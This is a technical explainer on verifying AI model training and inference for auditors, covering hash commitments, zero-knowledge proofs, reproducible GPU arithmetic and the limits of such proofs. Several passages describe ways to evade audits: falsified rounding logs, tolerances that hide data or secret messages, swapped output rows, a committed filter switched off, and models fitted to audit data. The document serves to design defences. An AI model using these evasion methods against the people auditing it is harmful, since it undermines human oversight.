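Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, is far beyond the reach of these systems. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to verify it without proving the whole calculation. The developer first publishes the hash over the training specification, dataset and starting weights. The rest of the protocol works as follows:

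1. The auditor picks random records from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves in zero knowledge that it followed the specification.
2. During the run, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six tensors in every layer at every step. For an 80-layer model, that makes 480 roots per step, which the developer publishes in a chain of hashes.
3. A device on the network independently hashes the data that passes between the machines.
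4. The auditor challenges the developer on particular steps, during the run or afterwards. The developer reloads the weights, repeats the step, and proves that the results match both its own commitments and the network record.

The network device is there because the developer produces all the other evidence. Without the device, the developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never took place. The device can be a passive tap that the auditor installs, or a network card that signs a report on its own software. The tap gives stronger evidence, but the card is easier to add to existing data centres. Neither can observe traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

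For each tensor it challenges, the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10^20. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is 63%. The commitments cover every training step, but the auditor checks only the steps it challenges, so a few steps on undisclosed data could still go undetected.

If the developer has committed to a limit on total computation, each step proof updates a running total and shows that it is still below the limit. If the limit is on content, such as the share of records that a public classifier flags, the developer proves the classifier's results on a random sample of the dataset.

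Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that pays for making the GPUs' results repeatable, and storage is a smaller expense. For a model with 405 billion weights, keeping the weights from the last 100 steps takes 81 TB. Allowing challenges to older steps would require the developer to keep every version of the weights or recompute them from saved checkpoints.

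They also estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. Both figures are projections for a system that nobody has built, and the proposal lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in zero knowledge, which nobody had done for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. A fundamental obstacle there would require redesigning the protocol. The network tap is also unfinished. In November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reported no known published design that commits to tensors as they cross the network.

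The proposal doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, although both are increasingly important at the frontier. For a mixture of experts, the developer would also have to commit to each routing choice made during the run. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has just generated, so the developer can't commit to the full dataset beforehand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds instead, so that an auditor could reproduce the text from the model's earlier weights. They would start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers, so the auditor doesn't have to verify the training of a separate scoring model.

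## Rounding recomputed weights so that their hashes agree

Replaying a training run reproduces the committed weights only if the machines used for both runs round numbers the same way, and different types of GPU usually don't. Two runs can therefore end with slightly different weights and no matching hashes, even if both were done honestly.

### Why two honest runs differ

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer has to round the result of almost every addition. The total can then depend on the order of the additions. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 in BF16 gives two different answers:

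```
(256 + 1) + 1  =  256 + 1  =  256      (257 is a tie, which rounds to 256)
256 + (1 + 1)  =  256 + 2  =  258

256 is stored as   0 10000111 0000000
258 is stored as   0 10000111 0000001
```

The two results differ by one bit. If this number is a weight, that bit changes every hash from its leaf to the root, and the auditor can't tell from the hashes how small the difference is. In training, the next step also starts from the altered weight, so the difference spreads.

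GPUs usually add BF16 products in FP32, which has 24 significant binary digits, so the errors are smaller but don't disappear. Each output of a large matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. The GPU divides these among many threads and then combines the partial sums. How it divides them depends on the chip, the software and the size of the job. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, notes that the matrix units of an A100 add eight BF16 products at a time to a running total, in an order fixed by the hardware. Other GPU generations do this differently.

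In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a reproducible one gives the same bits on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software provides only determinism. For reproducibility, Donaghy and colleagues had to deal with several causes of mismatches:

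| Cause | How devices differ | Remedy in *OPEN-1B* |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Each device groups long sums in its own way | Use one fixed order everywhere |
| Multiplying and then adding | Some programs round once for a × b + c, others twice | Always round twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Apple GPUs treat them as zero, while Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default | Treat them as zero everywhere |
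| Random numbers | The same seed gives different sequences | Compute each number directly from the seed and its position |

Srivastava and colleagues also ran into the problem with random numbers. Across five types of GPU, a standard PyTorch function gave identical random numbers for the same seed only when they asked for at most 40,960 at a time. They solved this by generating longer lists in pieces of that size.

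### Why rounding alone usually fails

Rounding can remove small differences between the two runs' weights, but it fails when two values fall on either side of a rounding boundary. To three decimal places, 0.123456 and 0.123457 both become 0.123, but 0.1234999 and 0.1235001, which are even closer together, become 0.123 and 0.124.

To see how often this happens, suppose both sides round to a grid of spacing g, and their values are a distance d apart, with d smaller than g. The rounding boundaries lie halfway between grid points, so they are also g apart. The two values land on different grid points when a boundary falls between them, which means that the lower value is within d of the next boundary. That is a stretch of length d in every interval of length g. If the values are spread evenly relative to the grid,

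```
P(mismatch) = d / g
```

Rounding therefore removes most differences but enlarges the rest from d to g. Srivastava and colleagues give an example of adding 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2. In FP32, one order of addition gives about 23.3828144 and another gives 23.3828125. Rounding these to FP16 gives 23.390625 and 23.375, which makes the gap about 8,000 times as wide.

For n weights, treating the mismatches as independent,

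```
expected mismatches  =  n · d/g
P(all n match)       =  (1 − d/g)^n  ≈  e^(−n·d/g)
```

With the example model's 70 billion weights, this gives:

| d/g | Expected mismatches | Chance that the whole model matches |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 70,000 | Practically zero |
| One in a billion | 70 | Practically zero |
| 10^−11 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10^−12 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 1.4 × 10^−13 | 0.01 | 99% |

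A 99% chance of a match therefore requires d to be about seven trillion times smaller than g. Computing in FP32 and rounding to BF16 leaves d far too large. For a weight of about 0.02, the spacing is 2^−29 in FP32 and 2^−13 in BF16. If the two runs differ by a single FP32 step, d/g is 2^−16, and about a million weights will mismatch. With FP64, which has 53 significant binary digits, a one-step difference gives a d/g of 2^−45, or 2.8 × 10^−14, which would be small enough to round 70 billion weights once.

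Training is harder because it involves a long chain of calculations. If the two sides round only at the end, their runs will have drifted apart by far more than one FP64 step. If they round after every operation, they have many more values to round. One training step of the example model on 4 million tokens might produce 50 trillion values, a figure scaled up from a small language model in the experiments below. Even with a d/g of 2^−45, one or two of these would mismatch at every step, and a single mismatch is enough to make the runs diverge.

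### How a rounding log works

Srivastava and colleagues let the auditor copy the developer's choices when a value is close to a boundary. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer computes the output of each layer in FP64.
2. It rounds each value to FP32. If the value is far enough from the grid point it rounds to, the developer records "up" or "down" in a log. Otherwise it records "ignore".
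3. The auditor does the same calculation and rounds its own values. Where the log gives a direction and the auditor's value went the other way, the auditor switches to the developer's direction.
4. Both sides continue from the rounded values, which are now identical.

They do this for both the forward and backward passes. Suppose the grid consists of whole numbers, and the developer computes 7.4999 where the auditor computes 7.5001. The developer rounds down to 7 and logs "down". The auditor would have rounded up to 8, but follows the log and also gets 7.

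The "ignore" entries are necessary because copying every rounding direction would create new errors. If the developer gets 7.0001 and the auditor gets 6.9999, the developer rounds down to 7 and the auditor rounds up to 7. If the auditor copied "down", it would get 6. The developer therefore logs a direction only when the value is further than a threshold τ from the grid point it rounds to. With τ at 0.25, the developer logs a direction for 7.4999, which is 0.4999 from 7, but not for 7.0001.

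The method works if d is smaller than both τ and g/2 − τ. The first condition ensures that, for each logged value, the auditor's value is on the same side of the grid point as the developer's. The second ensures that the developer logs every value that the auditor might round to a different grid point. Srivastava and colleagues require only that d be smaller than both g and 2τ. The difference hardly matters in practice, because d is typically millions of times smaller than g.

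A higher threshold means more "ignore" entries, which compress well. At τ = 0.25g, half of all values get a direction. Srivastava and colleagues tuned τ for each kind of operation, based on how much its results varied between GPUs. They could raise it to 0.465g for an ordinary matrix multiplication and 0.499g for normalization, but only to 0.305g for a convolution, an operation common in image models. If values are spread evenly, about 7% of them get a direction in matrix multiplication, 0.2% in normalization and 39% in convolution.

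### What the experiments found

Srivastava and colleagues needed the log to get exact matches with ResNet-50 and GPT-2. Without it, the runs diverged, both in ordinary FP32 and in FP64 with rounding. ResNet-50 made 100 passes through a set of 50,000 small images, and GPT-2 trained on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. The team tried every pairing of developer and auditor GPUs, which had between 3,840 and 10,752 cores.

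| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log with one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log with five entries per byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| The same log, compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections the auditor made | About 25 | About 21 |
| Time without rounding or disk writes | 24 s | 8 s |
| Developer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

Each entry has three possible values, so five entries have 243 possible combinations and fit in one byte, which can hold 256. Almost all of this storage is unused, since the auditor used only 20 to 25 of the hundred million or more entries in a typical step. Srivastava and colleagues call storage their main limitation and suggest predicting which values will diverge.

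At 96 MB per step, a full log for the ResNet-50 run takes up about 7.5 TB, while the model itself is 92 MB. The GPT-2 log is about 43 GB. If log size grows with the number of layers, their width and the number of tokens, the example model would need more than 10 TB of logs for each step of 4 million tokens.

Rounding and logging slowed the developer by 17% to 38% and the auditor by 29% to 69%. These figures may leave out much of the slowdown from switching to higher precision. An H100 can do about 15 times as many operations per second in BF16 as in FP64, so a developer who switched from BF16 to FP64 would lose far more than a third of its speed.

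Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, also object that nothing guarantees that errors stay in the extra digits. However, they understate the size of the logs relative to the model by attributing 18 MB per step to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, when the model in the experiment had 117 million.

### Why coarser rounding needed no corrections

Srivastava and colleagues also tried coarser grids, zeroing as many as the last six binary digits of each FP32 number. Accuracy didn't change, and with five or six digits zeroed, the auditor made no corrections. This might suggest that rounding alone works if the grid is coarse enough.

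The d/g argument explains most of the result. Each digit removed doubles g, so it should halve the number of corrections. For ResNet-50, starting from the measured 25:

| Digits removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections per step, measured | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrections per step, predicted | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The measurements follow the prediction closely for the first three digits and then fall below it. When fewer than two corrections are expected per step, a few steps with none would be unsurprising. The GPT-2 counts fall faster at first, but that model's starting count varied widely from step to step.

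The coarser grid made mismatches rare for a small model, but not impossible. An average of zero in a test can't rule out one mismatch in several thousand steps, which would be enough to ruin a long replay. The example model would have many more mismatches because it has many more values to round. At the d/g that predicts 0.4 corrections per step for ResNet-50, the example model's 50 trillion values would produce roughly 40,000 mismatches per step. A developer can use a coarser grid to shrink the log but should still keep one.

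### How a developer could misuse the log

A log gives the developer some control over the result the auditor reaches. Srivastava and colleagues consider a developer who knows which GPU the auditor will use. If n values lie so close to a rounding boundary that the auditor would accept either direction, the developer can choose among 2^n slightly different models. The ResNet-50 run had about 25 such values per step, or about two million in total.

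They reply that every one of these models comes from the agreed data and settings, so the developer can't use the log to insert a backdoor of its choice. They also measured a distance of 1.1 between the weights of two models trained on different GPUs, compared with 133 for two models trained on the same data in a different order. A client who would accept any order of the data should therefore also accept any of these models.

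This is reassuring about accidental differences, but a dishonest developer would choose the rounding directions deliberately, and Srivastava and colleagues leave the effects of that to future work. Their published auditing procedure also gives the developer more freedom than the researchers assume. The auditor follows a logged direction without checking that its own value is near a rounding boundary, so a false log entry could move almost any value by one FP32 step.

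An auditor can prevent this by refusing to follow the log unless its own value is very close to a rounding boundary. It should also count the corrections, since an honest developer's log for a model of this size contains a few dozen per step, not thousands. The developer should commit to the log along with the checkpoints, so that it can't write a new one after learning which GPU the auditor has.

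### Replaying on the same type of hardware

An auditor with the same type of GPU and the same software may not need to round anything. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran language models with unmodified inference software on rented Nvidia GPUs. Repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different physical cards from different hosting companies. The exceptions were a few models with integer-compressed weights, whose software used atomic additions. These let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

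The results matched only when several conditions were the same, including the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together). A busy server handles larger batches, which changes how the software divides its sums. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Software versions can also matter. Internal values changed by 1% to 5% between two versions of Nvidia's CUDA software.

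For an exact replay of a reply, Cankaya's list of what the provider must record is short:

- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the number format the server uses;
- how the provider splits the model across GPUs;
- the software versions and any custom code;
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list that includes driver versions, the order of requests and the state of the server's cache. It calls these records necessary but warns that an exact match can still fail.

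A provider can also use software whose results don't depend on the batch size. Cankaya says an early version, from Thinking Machines Lab, reduces throughput by about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for a later version in SGLang, a popular inference program. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-independent software it uses for its V4 models. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that uses the same-hardware approach, with custom GPU programs, fixed driver versions and a fixed order of addition.

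For inference, the auditor may not need the GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It matched four types of GPU exactly for one half of a model layer, and reproduced all 71 million values tested for the other half, which contains attention, at a length of 4,000 tokens. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day, at 6,000 tokens each, for a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server processors, or at least 30 when the extra computation needed to imitate the GPU is included. If the provider had misreported one request in a thousand, the auditor would detect it from this sample 96% of the time. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or training.

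### Deterministic training

Training is harder to repeat than inference because the backward pass often uses atomic additions. Developers can replace the GPU programs that run these operations, known as kernels, with deterministic ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Each training step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the extra time went to the backward pass of attention, which on its own runs 23% to 82% slower in deterministic mode.

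The test divided the stored weights among the GPUs and gathered them when needed. Large models often also use tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs each compute part of the same matrix multiplication and then add up their partial results. For results above 128 MB, Nvidia's fastest method of adding them within one machine isn't deterministic. The deterministic alternatives have 64% or 89% less bandwidth.

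Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better of these could add 6% to 10% to the time per step. They expect the actual slowdown to be small in typical set-ups, because the GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time, but they haven't tested this in a full run. They propose writing a program that always adds the results in the same order, which should be possible because the number of GPUs and the size of the results don't change during training.

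Deterministic kernels are the lowest-overhead way to get matching hashes, but they require the auditor to use the same type of hardware as the developer. *ReplayAudit* requires an exact match despite this limit, on the grounds that an attacker could use a tolerance to shift the model gradually. For a large model, the auditor may have to rent the same type of GPU, possibly years later, or use the developer's machines under supervision.

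### Making every device follow the same order

To get matching hashes on different hardware, the two sides can use operations that fix the order of every sum. In *Verde*, Arun and colleagues describe a library of such operations, RepOps, from the company Gensyn. Its matrix multiplication lets the GPU compute the entries of the result in parallel but always adds up each entry in the same order:

```
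for every row i and column j:        # in any order, in parallel
    sum = 0
    for k = 1 to K:                  # always in this order
        sum = sum + A[i,k] · B[k,j]
    C[i,j] = sum
```

The auditor needs no log, and the developer can't influence the rounding. The main cost is speed. Compared with the standard software, also running in FP32, RepOps took this much extra time:

| Model and GPU | Inference | Training |
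|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning) |

This version supported only FP32 on a single GPU, so a developer who normally trains in BF16 would lose that format's speed advantage.

By September 2026, Gensyn had extended the approach to a cluster. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights, using 8-bit integers for most of its matrix multiplications. Anyone can replay one of its training steps on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. The order of the training data does not depend on the number of GPUs, so one device can process the same examples as the whole cluster did. The developer publishes a checkpoint every 100 steps, and volunteers can divide the steps among themselves.

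*OPEN-1B* shows that exact replay across hardware is possible for a real training run. But its model is about 40 times smaller than the example model, and everything about it is public. A developer also has to choose this approach before training starts, so an auditor can't use it to replay a March model trained with ordinary software.

### Integer arithmetic

Adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of at least 131,000 such products. The sums of 8,192 products in the example model would fit easily.

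*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026), from the company Pelloran, describes inference software that does its matrix multiplications in integers and gives the same SHA-256 hash on a GPU and a CPU. Using integers also lets an auditor check that C is the product of A and B with Freivalds' algorithm. The auditor picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B again. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that this check fails for floating-point numbers, because the two sides round differently even when C is correct.

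However, integers cover a much narrower range than floating-point numbers of the same size. *ReplayAudit* tried integer arithmetic for language models, found problems with range and overflow, and went back to floating point. Converting a finished model to integers also changes it slightly, as with FlashProve and Sable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues knew of no frontier model pre-trained entirely in 8-bit integers.

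### Accepting a small difference

The developer and auditor can also check that their numbers are close enough instead of requiring equal hashes. The developer still commits to its values with a Merkle tree but must also reveal the values themselves, because comparing hashes doesn't show how far apart two numbers are. This requires sending more data and reveals more to the auditor.

*TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a model, using two kinds of tolerance. The first is the largest rounding error that floating-point arithmetic could cause, which is safe but loose. The second is based on how much the results differ when the model runs on several types of GPU. For language models, these measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. Recording what the method needs added 0.3% to the response time of a model with 8 billion weights.

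*TAO* tested the tolerances by searching for small changes to the intermediate values that would alter the model's answer without exceeding any limit. Up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded on the 8-billion-weight model under the worst-case tolerances, but none succeeded under the measured ones, even when the limits were tripled. This is good evidence against the attacks tried, but it doesn't prove that no attack works. Measured tolerances also require a committee with an honest majority to settle the final dispute, while anyone can check the worst-case ones. The method assumes that the model's weights are public, or at least available to the people checking the model.

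Su and colleagues apply a similar idea to training. Their scheme, OVIG, compares gradients, the numbers that determine how training changes each weight. They used honest replays on ten types of GPU to set the limit on how much the gradients may differ. The scheme wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time when the training settings were unchanged, and at most 1.1% of the time when a limit was reused under different conditions. If each interval separately had a 0.5% chance of being wrongly rejected, an audit of 50 intervals would reject an honest provider 22% of the time, so the auditor needs a rule for rechecking failures.

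None of the attacks Su and colleagues tested succeeded, including one designed to stay within the limit. The scheme added 14.3% to the computation, and the provider could save its state only every 2,000 steps. But they claim to catch only deviations that push the gradients past the limit.

An auditor can check inference with even less data. The provider saves only the largest intermediate values for each stretch of text, because rounding changes these least in proportion to their size. The auditor reruns the request and checks that the new values roughly match the saved ones. This can expose a substituted model, but it leaves most of the values unchecked.

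Any tolerance leaves room for changes that the auditor can't distinguish from rounding. If it left one free bit in each of the example model's weights, a developer could hide almost 9 GB of data. Cankaya argues for exact replay because a provider could likewise hide secret messages in replies. The risk is probably acceptable to an auditor who mainly suspects a cheaper model or skipped training. It is harder to accept between rival governments, or when the auditor suspects a carefully hidden backdoor.

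### Choosing a method

The two sides should settle the method before training starts, because most of the exact ones require the developer to train or keep records in a particular way. They can work through the options in this order:

1. **No replay needed.** If the auditor only wants to know whether layer 40 belongs to the March model, or whether a record is in the dataset, it hashes the stored bytes and should reject any request to allow for rounding.
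2. **Same hardware.** If the auditor can use the same type of GPU and the same software, it should insist on equal hashes. For inference, the developer records the batch sizes and other settings. For training, it also uses deterministic kernels, at a cost of a few percent.
3. **Different hardware, inference.** The auditor can imitate the developer's GPU on ordinary processors if a suitable program exists for that chip and model. Otherwise it needs a tolerance for each operation.
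4. **Different hardware, training not yet started.** Reproducible operators give equal hashes if the developer can afford the slowdown, and integer arithmetic does so if the model can be trained that way. A rounding log is an option for small models.
5. **Different hardware, training already finished.** If the developer used ordinary software and kept no log, the auditor can only check for approximate agreement, and only if the developer saved enough checkpoints and settings to repeat parts of the run.

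Before a long training run, both sides should replay a few steps on the auditor's machines and compare the hashes. If the hashes differ, the developer can still change a setting or record more information, which may be impossible once training is over.

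## What the proofs do and do not show about behaviour

None of the methods so far tests what a model does. They establish that certain numbers are the ones the developer committed to, that a server used them, or that training on certain data produced them. To reach a judgement about safety, an auditor also needs test results and several premises that no hash can supply. For layer 40 of the March model, the whole argument runs:

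```
Checked:     layer 40 matches the March root
Tested:      the auditor found no dangerous behaviour
Coverage:    the tree contains everything that affects what the system does
Service:     customers get the committed system
Whole:       what the auditor learned from some parts holds for all of them together
Carry-over:  what held in the tests also holds in use
Therefore:   the deployed system is safe
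```

If coverage, service, whole or carry-over fails, the conclusion no longer follows, even though every inclusion proof is still valid.

### Coverage: one model under two names

Anthropic offers the same model in two versions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release calls them "two configurations" of one model. A Merkle tree over the weights alone would give both versions the same root. An auditor who tested Fable and certified that root would also have certified Mythos, which performs some tasks that Fable blocks.

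Fable's answers can also come from another model. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, separate classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The system passed any such request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, but these are the sessions that matter most in a safety audit. A tree for Fable 5 would therefore also need to include the classifiers, the rule for switching models and the root of Opus 4.8. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

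Some influences on behaviour can't go into a tree. Brundage and colleagues list search engines, regularly updated databases and stored memories of users among the things that can change a system's risk while its weights stay the same. The developer can commit to a list of tools and their permissions, but not to what a web search will return next week. The auditor has to test how the system responds to misleading or hostile content, and note in its findings that the root doesn't cover such content.

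### Service: a filter that is in the tree but switched off

Suppose the March tree contains a safety filter that blocks any reply with a risk score above 0.8. The developer opens the filter's leaves, and the inclusion proofs are valid. But an engineer has switched the filter off for one large customer, using a setting in the command that starts the server. That command is outside the tree, so the proofs for the March files remain valid.

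Enclaves and proofs of inference can connect a Merkle root to live replies, but only for the components they cover. For example, a valid proof that the committed weights produced a reply doesn't show that an output filter then examined it.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system. If the service refuses a request, the refusal may have come from either the filter or the model.

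If the developer opens the filter to the auditor, the auditor can run a better test by sending requests through ordinary customer accounts and running its own copy of the filter on the replies. If the copy gives a reply a score of 0.93, high enough to block it, and the service delivered it anyway, the committed filter wasn't working on that account. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may change its settings for only some users or at certain times of day, so the auditor needs several kinds of account and should spread the tests over weeks. The auditor could still miss an exception made for a single customer.

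### Whole: two swaps in a tiny network

A single layer, such as layer 40, does nothing useful by itself, since its output is a list of numbers for the next layer. Even comparing complete Merkle roots shows only whether something changed. A small network is enough to show that a model's hash can change without its behaviour changing.

The network classifies insurance claims. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, "approve" and "deny". Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Each output multiplies the hidden values by its own weights and adds the results, and the output with the higher score is the decision. For the inputs 3 and 2, the first hidden unit gives 2·3 + 1·2 = 8 and the second gives 1·3 + 4·2 = 11. "Approve" then scores 6·8 + 3·11 = 81, and "deny" scores 2·8 + 3·11 = 49.

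The table compares this network with two altered versions. The hashes use the toy function from the eight-tensor example, with one leaf for each pair of weights.

| | Original | Hidden units swapped | Outputs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of hidden unit 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Weights of hidden unit 2 | (1, 4) | (2, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Weights of "approve" | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | (2, 3) |
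| Weights of "deny" | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (6, 3) |
| Hidden values | 8 and 11 | 11 and 8 | 8 and 11 |
| Scores | Approve 81, deny 49 | Approve 81, deny 49 | Approve 49, deny 81 |
| Leaves | 157, 369, 471, 323 | 369, 157, 609, 277 | 157, 369, 323, 471 |
| Root | 841 | 921 | 905 |

Swapping the hidden units, along with their output weights, changes all four leaves and the root. But each score is still the sum of the same two products, in a different order, so the network makes the same decision on every input. Swapping the outputs changes only two of the four leaves but reverses every decision, apart from ties.

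Both swaps are possible in the example model. It has the dimensions of Meta's model, so each layer has 28,672 hidden units in its larger calculation. The developer can arrange these units in any order, and the number of possible orders has about 115,000 digits. Swapping two of them changes three of the 723 tensors. The model's answers stay the same in exact arithmetic, but on a real GPU the new order of addition can change the last digits of its results.

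Changing very few weights can reverse a model's decisions. The matrix that turns the model's internal values into text has a row of 8,192 weights for each token. If "approve" and "deny" are single tokens, swapping their rows makes a model that answers with one word give the opposite decision. The swap moves 16,384 of the 70 billion weights, all in one tensor, so 722 of the tree's 723 leaves stay the same. An auditor who opens only layer 40 would find that its weights match the original commitment.

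An auditor shouldn't treat a changed root as evidence of changed behaviour, or a small number of changed leaves as evidence of a small change in behaviour. If the root changes, the auditor can't rely on the old test results until someone explains the difference. When the cause is harmless, the developer can often prove it. For example, if the developer only reordered units, it can disclose the new order, and a supervised program can apply that order to the March tensors and check that the result has the new root. Without such a proof, the auditor has to test again.

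If the developer swapped the rows for "approve" and "deny" before March, the root never changes. The tree commits the developer to a model with its approvals and denials reversed, and only a test would reveal the reversal.

Components that are safe separately can form an unsafe system, so checking each one isn't enough. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but enables harm inside an agent, which chains together many tool calls. The auditor would need to test the whole agent with the tools and permissions it has in service. Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a company by its best-behaved system. A root for the public product is no evidence about an internal research model with fewer safeguards.

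### Carry-over: high scores that don't last

A developer could satisfy every other premise and still pass an audit with a bad model. Luck and colleagues showed this for schemes in which a developer commits to a model and proves its test results in zero knowledge. Their example model was over 99% accurate on known audit data but under 30% accurate on fresh cases.

The cryptography worked as intended. The model that passed the tests was both the committed model and the one in service. But the proof covered only a fixed list of test cases, and customers also send inputs that aren't on it.

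Luck and colleagues found the same gap for fairness using six well-known datasets on subjects such as income, credit and criminal justice. Some models gave men and women favourable decisions at almost the same rate on the audit data, but on fresh data the difference was close to the largest possible. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't reliably flag a problem. A valid proof of training wouldn't have helped either, since the developer chooses the training data.

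Most of the experiments used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. Luck and colleagues have only preliminary results for neural networks, and none of the datasets requires a large language model. The figures are therefore a reason for auditors to handle test data carefully, but they do not estimate how far the example model's scores might fall.

Three of the nine published schemes examined were vulnerable outright. Three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used public test data, which their designers suggest or allow. The remaining three resist the problem but, like the others, they certify results only for the cases tested.

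### Committing first and testing on fresh data

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose depends on the order of events. The developer has to commit to the model before anyone draws the test cases, so that it can't fit the model to them. In practice:

1. The two sides agree on the population the test cases will come from, the number of cases and the pass mark.
2. The developer commits to the model and registers the root.
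3. The auditor draws the cases at random from that population, independently of the model and its training data.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the cases and proves the results in zero knowledge. Alternatively, the auditor runs the test in an enclave that also hashes the model.
5. The auditor compares the error rate with the pass mark.

Drawing the test cases late makes them representative of the untested cases. The auditor may not open any leaves in this kind of test. Choosing leaves after the commitment serves a different purpose, which is to protect against tampering in parts of the tree that nobody opens.

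Even if an auditor writes new questions and keeps them secret, the developer may be able to predict much of the test if the questions copy the style of a public benchmark. Luck and colleagues found that knowing even a small fraction of the audit data could be enough.

The test cases also lose their value once the developer has seen them. The developer needs the inputs to produce a zero-knowledge proof, so each new model requires a new set. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering fresh data regularly, testing continuously on customers' requests, or using a joint computation that hides the questions from the developer. Each option has drawbacks. For example, fresh expert questions are expensive, and customers' requests may be private.

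The remedy doesn't work for claims about the training data, such as a promise that training protected the privacy of individual records, because the developer supplies that data and the auditor can't replace it with a fresh sample. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, so that the developer can't copy or invent records, but they leave the system's design to future work.

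### How many test cases an audit needs

Suppose the auditor tests n independent cases, each of which the model gets right or wrong. Let δ be the largest acceptable gap between the error rate in the test and the true error rate over the whole population. Then

```
P(gap larger than δ)  ≤  2 · e^(−2nδ²)
```

For a gap of at most 2 percentage points with 99% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.01:

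```
n  ≥  ln(2 / 0.01) / (2 · 0.02²)  =  5.298 / 0.0008  ≈  6,623
```

About 6,600 cases are therefore enough, whether the model has a million weights or 70 billion, and however large the population is. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, while extra confidence is cheap:

| Margin | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
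| 2 points | 4,612 | 6,623 | 9,502 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |

The pass mark has to allow for the margin. Suppose the two sides agree that a model may be wrong 5% of the time. Under Luck and colleagues' rule, with a margin of 2 percentage points, the auditor passes any model that is wrong in at most 7% of test cases. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less then has at most a 1% chance of failing, and a model with a true error rate above 9% has at most a 1% chance of passing. Models with true error rates between 5% and 9% may pass or fail, and the auditor has to decide whether that is tolerable.

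A developer who fails the audit can commit to another model and try again. If a bad model has a 1% chance of passing each time, the chance that at least one passes in 69 attempts is about half. To keep the total risk at 1% over 100 attempts, the auditor needs about 12,400 fresh cases for each attempt. The auditor also needs a log of every attempt, since a developer might otherwise report only the last.

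An average over the population can hide a problem in a small group. If the group makes up 2% of customers, a random sample of 6,623 contains about 132 of its members, and the margin of error for the group is 14 percentage points. An auditor who cares about the group should draw a separate sample from it.

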